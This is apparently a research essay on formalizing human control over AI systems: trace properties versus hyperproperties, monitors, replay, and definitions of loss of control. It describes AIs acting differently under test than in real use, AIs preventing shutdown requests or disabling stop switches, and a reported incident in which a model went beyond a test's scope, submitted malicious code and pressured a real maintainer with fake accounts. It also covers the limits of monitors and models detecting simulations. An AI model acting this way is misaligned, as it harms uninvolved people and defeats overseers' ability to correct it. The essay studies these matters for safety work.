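| stop at step 5 | minor for four steps, then idle | minor for four steps, then idle |
| stop at step 2 | minor for one step, then idle | minor for four steps, then idle |
| none at all | minor forever | minor for four steps, then idle |

Suppose the human signals stop at step 5. Both AIs then do what the human asked and produce the same trace under the same circumstances, but the signal made a difference only to the listening AI. A condition on the actual trace alone therefore cannot determine whether the signal made a difference.

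The supporter can rule out the clockwork AI without comparing traces. The rule "idle at every step from the first stop signal on" is a trace property, and the clockwork AI breaks it when the human sends the stop signal at step 2. But an AI that always idles obeys this rule on every trace. If the human sends the stop signal at step 1, the always-idle AI produces the same trace as the listening AI, although the signal had no effect on what it did.

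To exclude the idle AI as well, the rule has to specify what the AI does when the human has not signaled stop, for example that it takes minor actions. The rule then dictates the AI's response to every signal again. The plant with the unconnected cable still satisfies it, because the AI there takes minor actions forever and no stop signal ever arrives. A trace property can require the right response to each signal, but not that the human be able to send more than one of them.

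*Human Control* (2023) draws a related distinction in its definitions of obedience. In its notation, H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown and S = 0 means that the AI shuts down. The stronger definition is

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

where "do" means that somebody makes the human request shutdown, whether or not the human would have done so. The weaker definition is P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, which says only that the human never in fact requests shutdown while the AI carries on. An AI that would ignore every request, but makes sure that the human never makes one, satisfies the weaker definition and fails the stronger.

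If all that matters is that no harm occurs, a trace property may be enough, and it makes no difference whether the AI stopped because of the signal or because of the clock. But people want control partly because they may not have listed every harm in advance. When something goes wrong that nobody listed, the human's signal helps only if the AI responds to it.

The objection that these requirements are speculative is weaker in a formal model than in ordinary life. What the AI would do after a different signal is another trace of the same system, and the verifier needs a model of that system anyway. The model can be wrong, but that risk applies to every guarantee that rests on it. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow counterfactual queries in a safety specification.

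The supporter's best remaining reply is that the listening AI and the clockwork AI run different programs. They therefore already differ at step 1, before the human has signaled anything, and a state could include the program.

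## Storing alternative traces, or the AI's policy, in the state

The proof that no added memory captures R4 assumes that the memory carried by a trace depends only on that trace. A supporter of state definitions can drop this assumption. The state could hold both traces if a requirement compares two, or the program that determines the AI's behavior if a requirement concerns what the AI would have done. Such additions can capture requirements that no record of the past can, but it is less clear that they count as history.

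### Two copies side by side

Self-composition means running several copies of a system side by side. Two copies of the eighteen-state model have 18 × 18 = 324 joint states, and each joint trace is a pair of ordinary traces that advance together. Every pair occurs, including each trace paired with itself, so a condition on all pairs of traces becomes a condition on each joint trace. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) states this as a theorem for any number of copies, provided every quantifier in the formula is "for every trace".

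R4 has this form, so a monitor can check it by reading both copies at once. The monitor starts in the mode *comparing* and changes mode as follows:

| Signals in the two copies | Actions in the two copies | Next mode | Joint states of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree | agree | comparing | 36 |
| agree | differ | violated | 72 |
| differ | agree or differ | released | 216 |

The monitor never leaves *released* or *violated*. The product has at most 324 × 3 = 972 states, and R4 is the invariant

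mode ≠ violated.

The combined system from the previous section is made up of a test system and a field system. The invariant holds when we pair the test system with itself, because both copies take minor actions at every step, and when we pair the field system with itself, because both copies idle. But pairing the combined system with itself also pairs test traces with field traces. If the human is silent in both copies, the signals agree at step 1 while one copy takes a minor action and the other idles, so the monitor goes to *violated*. The earlier proof does not apply to this invariant because combining two systems creates pairs of traces that neither system had.

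Proving such an invariant can be as simple as proving the one for R1. Suppose a deterministic AI acts on the human's present signal and an internal memory that stores only the human's past signals. The engineer strengthens the invariant to "mode ≠ violated, and while the mode is *comparing*, both copies have the same memory". Every step preserves this stronger invariant, because equal memories and equal signals lead to equal actions and equal new memories.

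A proof about PharOS, an industrial real-time system, needed a second trace even though it stored the full history in the state. PharOS has several agents that exchange messages, and its designers wanted each agent's behavior to be independent of the order in which the system schedules the agents' actions. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) describes an earlier proof of this by Azaiez and colleagues, who added a variable that stored all previous states, which is the full history h. They still had to define a second complete behavior separately for comparison. Lamport and Schneider show that using two copies of the system turns the problem into an ordinary invariant, without the history variable.

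If the copies run in step and the AI pauses for one step in one of them, the monitor may report a difference that is only a delay. Lamport and Schneider compare a trace to a film of an execution, which may contain more or fewer frames, and they repeat frames until the matching steps line up. This is not always appropriate for R4, because an AI that responds more slowly in tests than in real use does treat the two differently. The engineer has to decide whether that difference matters.

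### Choosing the partner trace

Self-composition alone does not work for R5, which requires each trace to have some suitable partner. The joint system includes the pair of each trace with itself, in which the signals never differ, so every AI would fail if R5 had to hold for every pair. Checking R5 therefore also requires a way to choose a partner for each trace.

Coenen and colleagues treat the choice of a second trace as a game. A challenger builds the first trace one step at a time, and after each step a responder adds a step to the second. If the responder has a strategy that always produces a suitable second trace, the requirement holds.

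R5 holds for the AI that performs minor actions until the human's first stop signal and then idles forever. The responder copies the circumstances of the challenger's trace. If the challenger's trace has a stop signal at step 1, the responder's has none; otherwise, the responder's has one at step 1. Either way, the two traces differ at step 1 in both signals and actions.

Lamport and Schneider do such proofs in TLA, the logic behind Lamport and Merz's specification language. The engineer writes the two copies as two sets of variables in one formula and supplies a *refinement mapping*, which calculates the state of the second copy, the partner, from the current state of the first. Here the mapping needs two history variables, which record whether this is step 1 and whether the human signaled stop at step 1. If the human did, the partner has no stop signal and takes minor actions forever. If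 not, the partner has a stop signal at step 1 and idles forever. The engineer then checks that each of the partner's steps follows the model's rules. Lamport and Schneider write that every published hyperproperty they found has a form their method covers, except those that involve probabilities.

This result helps the supporter, since the proof adds only ordinary history variables. But the proof also has to show that the partner is a trace of the system. If we remove every trace with a stop signal, the history variables stay the same on the remaining traces, but the calculated partner may no longer be one of them.

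A responder who sees only the past can also lose when R5 is true. Consider an AI that takes a minor action at every step except possibly step 2, where its action depends on the signal at step 1 and the circumstance at step 2:

| Signal at step 1 | Action if step 2 is a test | Action if step 2 is real use |
|---|---|---|
| none | minor | minor |
| approve | idle | minor |
| stop | minor | idle |

This AI violates R4, but it meets R5 because each column contains both actions, so a different signal at step 1 could always have changed the action at step 2. Suppose the challenger is silent at step 1. The responder must choose a signal before the challenger chooses the circumstance at step 2. If the responder approves, the challenger makes step 2 real use. If the responder signals stop, the challenger makes it a test. If the responder is silent too, the circumstance doesn't matter. In all three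 cases both copies take minor actions forever, and the responder loses.

A prophecy variable solves this by predicting at step 1 whether step 2 will be a test. The responder then approves if the prediction is "test" and signals stop if it is "real use". In Coenen and colleagues' method, the variable may take any value, and the requirement has to hold only if the prediction is right. They prove that the extended system meets this weaker requirement exactly when the original system meets the original one. The prediction must be about the challenger's trace only. If it were about the partner, the responder could win by making the prediction false instead of finding a suitable partner.

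Coenen and colleagues also show that predictions written in LTL are not always enough. In their counterexample, the responder needs to know whether something will stop at an even or an odd step, and LTL cannot express that distinction. In *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022) instead allow any prediction that a finite automaton on infinite traces can recognize. They prove that, for any finite-state system and any requirement of the form "for all these traces there are some others", finitely many such predictions let the responder win exactly when the requirement holds.

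Beutner and Finkbeiner's construction is simplest when the condition on the paired traces is a safety property. An automaton tracks this condition, and there is one prediction for each combination of an automaton state and a system state s. The prediction is true if some continuation from s would make a suitable partner for the rest of the challenger's trace. The responder only moves to states whose prediction is true. This rule is not enough for R5, which requires the signals and actions to *eventually* differ, because the responder could follow it and still postpone the difference forever. They therefore use predictions that also identify which next state leads to progress soonest.

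In general, the method works by storing facts about other traces as well as the challenger's future. The prediction "Step 2 will be a test" is a fact about one trace, but "Some continuation from s would make a suitable partner" also depends on which continuations the system has.

Another solution is to give the challenger less information. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* proves that a game of this kind gives the right answer for every requirement with one change of quantifier. To test R5, the challenger tries to produce a trace that has no partner, but it can't see what the responder does. Against the AI in the table, the challenger must choose a circumstance at step 2 without knowing the responder's signal, and a suitable partner exists for every choice. No prophecy is necessary, but games in which players see only part of the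 position are harder to solve.

### What the human can tell

R3 requires the human to have a strategy for bringing the AI to idle, and the earlier calculation assumed that the human can see the AI's position. If the human can't see it, they may have a way to stop the AI but be unable to tell when to use it.

Suppose an AI alternates between *listening* and *busy* at every step while the human waits. A stop signal sends a listening AI to *idle*. A busy AI treats the signal as a fault and permanently disconnects the stop switch, which puts it *out of reach*. A status lamp is green whether the AI is listening or busy, and nobody knows which state it started in.

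If the AI is listening, the human can stop it now. If it is busy, the human can wait one step and then stop it. So R3 holds in both positions. But the human doesn't know whether the AI is listening or busy, and waiting doesn't help because the lamp stays green. Any plan for when to send the first stop signal therefore fails for one of the two starting positions.

We can turn this into a state condition by adding a variable K, the set of positions compatible with everything the human has seen and done. At each step, K becomes the set of positions that could follow from its members after the human's latest move, minus those the lamp rules out. Here K starts as {listening, busy} and stays the same while the human waits.

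The backward calculation from R3 now works on sets instead of positions:

- Start: {idle} is on the list.
- Round 1: {listening} joins, because a stop signal leads to {idle}.
- Round 2: {busy} joins, because waiting leads to {listening}.
- {listening, busy} never joins, because waiting leads back to the same set and a stop signal may put the AI out of reach.

To require that the human can stop the AI and can tell how is therefore to require the invariant that K is always on the list. The invariant fails for this AI, but if the designer adds a second lamp that lights up when the AI is busy, K always has one member and the invariant holds until the human makes a mistake.

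The drawback is the number of possible sets. A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of states, which is 15 for the four positions here and 262,143 for the eighteen-state model. Many of these sets may never occur.

Requirements about what one party knows of another's knowledge add much more to the state. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* gives a formula for one agent knowing that another does not know whether something is true. A tester might similarly want to know that nothing an AI has observed reveals whether it is under test. The state then needs a set for the AI, and the tester's set must be made up of combinations of a state and an AI's set that contains it. The eighteen-state model has 18 × 2¹⁷ = 2,359,296 such combinations, so there are up to 2^2,359,296 − 1 possible sets for the tester, a number with about 710,000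 digits.

### What it costs to check a comparison

The cost of checking a hyperproperty depends mainly on how often the formula switches between "for every trace" and "for some trace". Finkbeiner gives the memory a checker needs in the worst case, in terms of the number of states in the system:

| Switches between quantifiers | Example | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | R4 | nondeterministic logarithmic space |
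| One | R5 | polynomial space (PSPACE) |
| Two | one agent's knowledge about another's | exponential space |
| Each further switch | | one more exponential |

A problem is in nondeterministic logarithmic space if it can be solved by a machine that has roughly enough memory to write down a few states at a time and may guess which step to look at next. An ordinary computer can solve any such problem in polynomial time. With two copies, for example, it examines at most n² pairs of states for each mode of the monitor. For PSPACE problems, the memory grows polynomially with n, but the best known methods may take exponential time.

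For R4, comparing traces therefore adds a moderate amount of computation, and Coenen and colleagues note that checking formulas without a switch is as hard as checking ordinary LTL formulas. The added computation can still be large in absolute terms. A model with twenty yes/no variables has about a million states, so two copies have about 1.1 trillion joint states.

For R5, an engineer can avoid much of the computation by supplying the responder's strategy. Coenen and colleagues show that checking then again needs only nondeterministic logarithmic space in the combined size of the system and the strategy. Checking also takes less computation if the model has no loops except in its final states, because, according to Finkbeiner, it then stays within PSPACE however many quantifier switches the formula has.

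### The policy as part of the state

The supporter's most ambitious version puts the AI's policy in the state, rather than a second trace, so that "it would have stopped if told" becomes a fact about the present. Such facts are ordinary. A glass that nobody ever drops can still be fragile because of how its material holds together now.

The simplest AIs in the eighteen-state model respond only to the present signal and circumstance. Such an AI's policy is a table with six entries, each of which is one of three actions, so there are 3⁶ = 729 policies. If the state contains the table, R4 requires each signal to have the same entry for test and real use, which is true of 27 policies. Assuming that the human can send any signal and any circumstance can come next, R5 requires the signals to make some difference both in tests and in real use. This is true of 576 policies, and 24 meet both requirements.

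A state that includes the policy also distinguishes the listening AI from the clockwork AI, even on the trace that both can produce.

However, storing the policy alone is not enough. In the plant with the unconnected stop cable, the AI has a perfectly responsive policy, but R5 fails because no stop signal reaches the AI. R3 depends on whether the AI can block a recall, which is a fact about the world model. The supporter therefore has to put the model's transition rules in the state too.

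If the state contains both the policy and the rules, conditions on the state can express all five requirements. The policy and the rules together determine every possible future, so these conditions can express R2, which no record of the past could. The same method works for any hyperproperty H. The policy and the rules determine the system T, so the engineer can write the state condition "T satisfies H", which holds in every reachable state exactly when the system satisfies H. The guaranteed-safe framework already lets a specification depend on the policy and the world model, so this condition adds nothing new to the framework.

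Storing the AI's policy in the state also doesn't make anything easier to prove. If the policy and the rules never change, every step trivially preserves a condition on them, so the only difficulty is checking that the condition holds at the start. That means checking whether T satisfies H, which is the engineer's original problem.

A person can answer that question for a table with six entries by reading the table. An AI that remembers the past may face 6 + 6² + 6³ + 6⁴ + 6⁵ = 9,330 different situations in the first five steps. If the AI is a neural network, its policy is stored as a long list of numbers, and any one of them may not correspond to "idle after a stop signal". To find out what the AI would do after a different signal, the engineer still has to study other traces, either by running the AI with that signal or by proving something about all such runs.

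### Three tests for added history

All these additions are variables in a state, but the original objection was about a state that records enough *history*. Abadi and Lamport describe an auxiliary variable as part of the internal state that somebody adds without affecting the externally visible behavior. Abadi, in *The Prophecy of Undo*, defines the values of history variables in terms of the current state and past behavior, and those of prophecy variables in terms of the current state and future behavior. These definitions suggest three tests:

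- **Same behavior:** if we hide the new variable, we get back exactly the original traces.
- **Fixed value:** within one system, a trace determines the value of the variable at every step.
- **Independence:** if two systems have a trace in common, the variable takes the same values along that trace in both.

Ordinary records pass all three. Lamport and Merz, for example, specify a machine that reports the average of the numbers it has received. One version stores every number, and the other stores only their count and sum. In both versions the trace alone determines what the machine stores.

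| Addition to the state | Same behavior | Fixed value | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| History variable | passes | passes | passes |
| Correct prediction about the same trace | passes | passes | passes |
| Second copy that may follow any trace | passes | fails | fails |
| Second copy that follows a strategy | passes | passes | fails |
| Set of positions the human considers possible | passes | passes | fails |
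| Policy and transition rules | passes | passes | fails |

If the state includes a second copy of the system that may follow any trace, each trace can be paired with every other, so the copy fails the fixed-value test. A strategy for choosing the copy's trace removes this freedom, but the chosen trace must still be a trace of the system. If we remove all traces with stop signals, any chosen trace that contained one has to change, so the copy fails the independence test.

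A fixed rule updates the set K from what the human sees and does, so K looks most like a history variable, but the rule also depends on what else could have happened. Suppose the alternating AI starts in *listening* and the human waits forever. If the system allows the AI to start in either position, K begins as {listening, busy}. If the AI always starts in *listening*, K begins as {listening}, even though the trace is the same.

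The policy fails the independence test because the listening AI and the clockwork AI can produce the same trace. It passes the fixed-value test only because each system here has one policy. If a model covers several candidate AIs, different policies may produce the same trace, and the policy then fails that test too.

The independence test matters most because the proof about R4 covers every variable that passes it. No such variable can turn R4 into a state condition, however much it stores. The fixed-value test is less important, since the guessing automaton for the twenty-step approval rule fails that test but still checks an ordinary trace property.

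### How far the word "state" can stretch

A supporter may reply that these tests only define "history", and that engineers can put whatever they like in a state. Modelers regularly add variables when a state does not determine what happens next, as Lamport does when he records which instruction a program will execute. An AI's weights are already in a computer's memory, so excluding them from the present state would be arbitrary.

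This is a good reason to include the policy in the state, but it is weaker support for the claim that state definitions are always enough. If a state may contain anything a requirement depends on, every requirement is a condition on states by definition. No example could then count against the claim, and it would give an engineer no reason to prefer one definition of control to another. The claim was interesting because it seemed to show that a record of one course of events was sufficient.

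The wider meaning of "state" doesn't make trace definitions unnecessary either. R4 becomes a condition on the policy and the transition rules, but it is still defined entirely by comparing the traces they can produce.

Some conditions on a program don't mention traces. For example, an engineer might require that the program be deterministic and receive no input except the human's signals. Any such program meets R4, and an inspector may be able to confirm from its design that it satisfies the condition. But the condition is stricter than R4, because it rejects a program that receives information about the circumstance and always ignores it. It would also rule out most useful AI systems, which need other information about the world. To decide which other inputs to allow, the engineer has to ask whether they could make the AI act differently in tests than in real use, which is the comparison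 that R4 makes.

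## What a monitor can tell from a single trace

In the proofs so far, the engineer had a model of the AI and could examine any trace in it. A runtime monitor checks an AI while it works, so it has only the traces that occur. This makes little difference for R1, because its monitor needs only one trace. But no single trace can prove a violation of R4, so the monitor needs a second one to compare with it.

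### Traces in parallel and in sequence

If two copies of the AI run at the same time, a monitor can read both step by step, using the same three modes as the self-composition monitor. With a hundred copies there are 4,950 pairs to compare. If one copy runs ahead of another, the monitor has to store the extra steps until the slower copy catches up.

More often, traces arrive one after another, for example one session on Monday and another on Tuesday. The monitor then has to store Monday's session, because Tuesday's may conflict with it. For R4, it can keep a table of the action the AI took after each sequence of signals so far. When a sequence occurs again, the monitor compares the new action with the old one. The table may need 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 entries for sessions of five steps, and about 5.2 billion for sessions of twenty. The monitor cannot safely delete any entry, because the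 next session may repeat its sequence with a different action.

A supporter of state definitions could treat all the sessions as one long trace, which makes the table a history variable and "no two sessions so far conflict" a condition on the state. This condition is weaker than R4 because it covers only sessions that have taken place. An AI that acts differently in tests and in real use will meet it as long as nobody has given the AI the same signals in both.

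Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) point out in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* that a monitor's observations grow when a trace gets longer or a new one begins, and that there is often no known limit on how many traces will come. A monitor can therefore refute R4 but never confirm it. It can neither refute nor confirm R5, because a trace without a partner may get one later, and a new trace without a partner may also appear.

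### Constructing the missing trace

Chalupa and colleagues let the monitor construct traces that it has not observed. The engineer supplies a *generator*, a function that takes observed traces and returns constructed ones. One of their examples is initial-state opacity, a security requirement. For every execution, there must be some execution that starts in a public state and looks the same to users who see only public information. A monitor that only observes can never report a violation, because a matching execution may still appear. Suppose a generator produces every execution that could start in a public state, and perhaps some that could not. If none of them matches the observed execution, no real one does either, so the monitor can report a violation.

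For R5, a generator could take a session and construct every session the AI might produce in the same circumstances but with different signals. If the AI's actions are the same in all of them, R5 is false. But a generator that constructs too many sessions will miss violations, just as a world model that allows too much can make R5 look true.

A monitor can sometimes construct the second trace itself instead of getting it from the system. For example, *linearizability* requires that when several users change data at the same time, the results are the same as if the operations had happened one at a time in some suitable order, even if the system never runs them that way. An observed trace contains finitely many operations, so the monitor can try all the orders.

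Once the engineer has fixed the generator, each observed trace in these examples passes or fails on its own. The monitored condition is then a trace property, which partly supports the objection. But the generator contains the information about alternatives, and for opacity or R5 someone had to get that information from a model of the system.

### A limit for every single-trace monitor

A monitor with one trace may still guess well whether the AI is compliant. The proof about R4 shows that a compliant AI could have produced any given trace, but not that it is as likely to do so as a noncompliant one. If most AIs that treat tests differently do so by idling, then idling during a test is some evidence of a violation.

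*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) calculates how accurate such guesses can be, using a privacy check as the example. An online assistant serves several customers. One asks for a detail from their own record, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states a value. The monitor reads the request and the reply and must approve or block the reply. The trace is clean if the value belongs to the customer who asked, and a leak if it belongs to someone else.

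*Balanced accuracy* is the average of two shares, the share of clean traces that the monitor approves and the share of leaks that it blocks. Guessing gives 50 percent. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of clean traces and P₁ that of leaks. The *total variation distance* between them, TV(P₀, P₁), is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of traces. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For any monitor that reads one trace,

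balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

To prove this, let A be the set of traces that the monitor approves. It approves a share P₀(A) of the clean traces and blocks a share 1 − P₁(A) of the leaks. Its accuracy is the average of the two, ½ + ½(P₀(A) − P₁(A)), and the difference in brackets is at most TV(P₀, P₁) by definition. A monitor that makes random choices is a mixture of monitors that don't, so its accuracy is an average of theirs and the same limit applies. A monitor reaches the limit if it approves exactly the traces that are more likely to be clean than leaks.

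The proof does not depend on how the monitor works, so the limit holds for any monitor, however capable. If the distance is 0.5, no monitor can exceed 75 percent accuracy, and if it is 0, none can do better than guessing. A longer record helps only if it makes the two distributions differ more. When Xu lengthened the sessions from 2 turns to 64 while keeping the distance at 0, average accuracy on single traces varied by only 0.7 percentage points.

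People can easily be wrong about whether the distance is 0. In an early version of the test, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand, and checks by two language models indicated that nobody could tell a leak from a single reply. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that had a natural order, the other customer's value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could do better than chance by blocking large values. The corrected test draws two values from a pool of four similar ones and tosses a coin to decide which belongs to the customer. The correction overturned three of Xu's findings.

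### How nine language models did

Xu tested nine language models as monitors, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With the distance at 0, their average balanced accuracy was as follows (six of the models for the last row):

| What the monitor receives | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
| One trace and an executed second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
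| One trace and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the executed second run, the service handles the same request again with a different customer's data present, and the rule blocks the reply if the stated value changes. When the models had to predict the second run instead, they mostly repeated the value they had just read. Their predictions matched the real value 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random guess from the pool. When they had the option to answer that they could not verify a reply, they used it in only 12.6 percent of these undecidable cases.

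The result for one trace is at the limit, so no future model can improve on it. The 90.0 percent result leaves room for improvement, because individual models scored between 70 and 100 percent with the same information.

In another test, one trace was enough to reveal the leak because the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address, which makes the distance 1. A 20-line program that checks whether a value belongs to the requested field scored 100 percent, but the nine models averaged 60.9 percent. Much of this shortfall arose because the models had not been told what to look for. Telling seven of them to check whether the value was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9 to 83.8 percent. The same instruction made no difference when the distance was 0.

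Xu found no sign that the more capable models did better, though with nine models only a large effect would have shown up. Most of the models were also old by late 2026, so the 60.9 percent is weak evidence of what current models can do, but the 50 percent limit still applies to them.

A monitor that works for one comparison may fail for another. Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, where an assistant's verdict on a claim follows the user's stated opinion. Monitors given an executed second run and a rule averaged 83.9 percent, but GPT-4o-mini, which had scored in the high nineties on leaks, fell to 50 percent.

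### Why random variation calls for more runs

Language models usually choose their actions partly at random. R4 forbids this even when the choice doesn't depend on the circumstance. To allow it, an engineer has to restate the requirement in terms of probabilities, for example that the AI is as likely to take each action in a test as in real use.

If every action is possible in both circumstances, no finite number of runs can prove a violation with certainty. The monitor can only estimate how often each action occurs. Xu proves that detecting a difference of ε between two probabilities, at a fixed error rate, takes a number of runs proportional to 1/ε², because the random error in an estimated frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. Suppose an AI takes minor actions in 50 percent of tests and 60 percent of real uses. With 200 runs of each kind, the difference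 is about twice its standard error, which is usually enough to notice. If the AI instead takes minor actions in 51 percent of real uses, the monitor needs 20,000 runs of each kind.

Someone also has to decide which differences count. In Xu's experiment the assistant's wording varied from run to run, so it made sense to compare only the stated values. This detected 99.7 percent of leaks in the requested value, but only 1.4 percent of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing whole replies detected 90.4 percent of the leaks elsewhere, but it also blocked 75.7 percent of clean replies. For R4, the engineer faces the same choice when deciding what to record as an action.

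### Replaying an incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organizations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

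The log of this run includes the model's reasoning, in which it referred to the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. The log doesn't show whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real, because that is a question about a different trace from the one recorded. After similar incidents in its own tests, Anthropic at first inferred that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements.

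*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim by replaying the scenario. On long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the detailed record of the model's actions. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating in various ways that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model continued from there for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses and no internet connection. The researchers ran this 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification.

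The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet with about four clarifications, when the researchers stopped to ask, the model answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. An explicit section telling it not to attack lowered the rate to 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. A model that stopped in one run out of ten would still attack in all 25 about 7 percent of the time.

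Replay can also show whether the recorded trace was typical. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the log from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The log of one of the earlier incidents looks reassuring because an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized that its target was real, but the model kept attacking in most of Anthropic's replays.

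Whether a model would have stopped if told can depend on what it is told and when, so the question has no single answer until someone specifies both. In replays of another earlier incident, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped immediately in 90 percent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier.

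### What replay assumes

Replay depends on someone being able to recreate the situation. In Xu's method, an overseer must be able to rerun the same request with another customer's data. In the institute's case, nobody could return the internet to its earlier state, so an AI model simulated the responses. Anthropic notes that simulated responses may differ from the originals and lead to unrepresentative behavior. Its replays also began partway through a run, so some of the harmful actions may have continued what the model was already doing.

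Replay results are also reliable only if the model does not change its behavior because it is in a replay. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it too often recognized that it was in a simulation. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, it concluded in its reasoning in 89 percent of runs that the responses it received were fabricated. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 9 percent of the incident replays, which makes its results easier to trust. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but it more often noted in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. The researchers think this awareness may explain part of the improvement over earlier models.

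The second assumption is a form of R4. A replay shows what the AI does after a different signal in a test, but we usually want to know what it would have done after that signal in real use. If the AI meets R4, it would do the same in both. If it doesn't, the replay may show only how the AI behaves in tests. Xu similarly warns that replay certifies particular executions and not a system's dispositions.

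Replay can therefore refute R4 but cannot establish it. If an AI makes no random choices, yet acts differently in a replay that gives it exactly the same signals as a real session, then the session's log and the replay are two traces that prove a violation.

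## Which kind of requirement published definitions of loss of control express

R1 to R5 each isolate one kind of requirement. Regulators and researchers define loss of control in ordinary language and often combine several kinds in one sentence.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The full text of that chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the risk of humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

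The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, describes scenarios in which AI systems are "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead had "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps that wording.

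In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found no agreed definition of loss of control. They propose degrees of it, based on severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The highest degree, Strict, covers maximal and permanent harm such as human extinction.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an AI that diverges from authorized constraints to the extent that the operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes".

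*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) first defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. It defines a goal as a desired state of the world or a set of such states.

None of these documents formalizes its definition. The classification in the table and the models in the discussion are reconstructions, which the documents' authors might not accept. A transition model specifies what may follow each combination of moves by the human and the AI.

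| Definition | Clause | What it concerns | What a formal version needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | losing | the past | history variable |
| | able to shut down | what could still happen | transition model |
| | able to direct or modify | what would have happened under other instructions | several traces |
| | reliably | how often something works, in one trace or across traces | history variable, or probabilities over all traces |
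| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | outside of anyone's control | the present, once somebody defines "control" | depends on that definition |
| | regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | what could still happen | transition model with costs |
| Stix and colleagues | severity | the past | history variable |
| | persistence | the past, or what could still happen | timer, or transition model |
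| | permanent | what must eventually happen, or what could | condition on infinite traces, or transition model |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | diverges from authorized constraints | the present state or the past | no addition, or history variable |
| | no longer able to prevent or constrain | what could still happen | transition model |
| | or revert | what could still happen, and the past | transition model and history variable |
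| Chin and colleagues | goals are sets of world states | the present state | no addition |
| | able to set and achieve goals | what could still happen | transition model |
| | not a foregone conclusion | what would have happened otherwise | several traces |

### What people are able to do

All five definitions depend in some way on what people can do. Shutting a model down is the simplest case because it has the same form as R3. People need a strategy that switches the model off no matter what it does, and a circuit breaker may give them one even if the model is hostile.

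Directing an AI is different, because an instruction works only if the AI acts on it. If the transition model allows any response to an instruction, nobody counts as able to direct the AI, however obedient it has been. A useful requirement has to start from the AI's actual policy and compare what the AI does after different instructions, as R5 does. Modifying an AI involves both kinds of requirement. Engineers may be able to replace the weights whatever the AI does, but to find out whether the change made a difference, they have to compare the AI's behavior with what it would have done without the change.

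The word "or" in the Code of Practice could mean that people lack control when they lack any one of the three abilities, or only when they lack all three. People can shut down an AI that always idles but cannot direct it, so they lack control of it under the first reading but not the second. In the definition by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" most naturally means that the operator can do none of these things. But a newsletter interview with them, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A: An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), leaves out "revert". An operator who can only undo harm afterwards has lost control under the newsletter's wording but not under their report's.

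The clause about regaining control raises a logical problem if "control" means that people have a strategy for eventually bringing the AI to idle. People with a strategy for regaining control could follow it and then bring the AI to idle, so they would already be in control. People who have lost control in this sense therefore have no strategy for regaining it.

Defining "control" with a deadline solves the problem. People control the AI if they can ensure that it is idle at the next step. In the earlier four-position model, people control a supervised or idle AI. They don't control a delegated AI, but they can regain control by recalling it. If the off switch can't reach the AI, nothing they do guarantees that they regain control.

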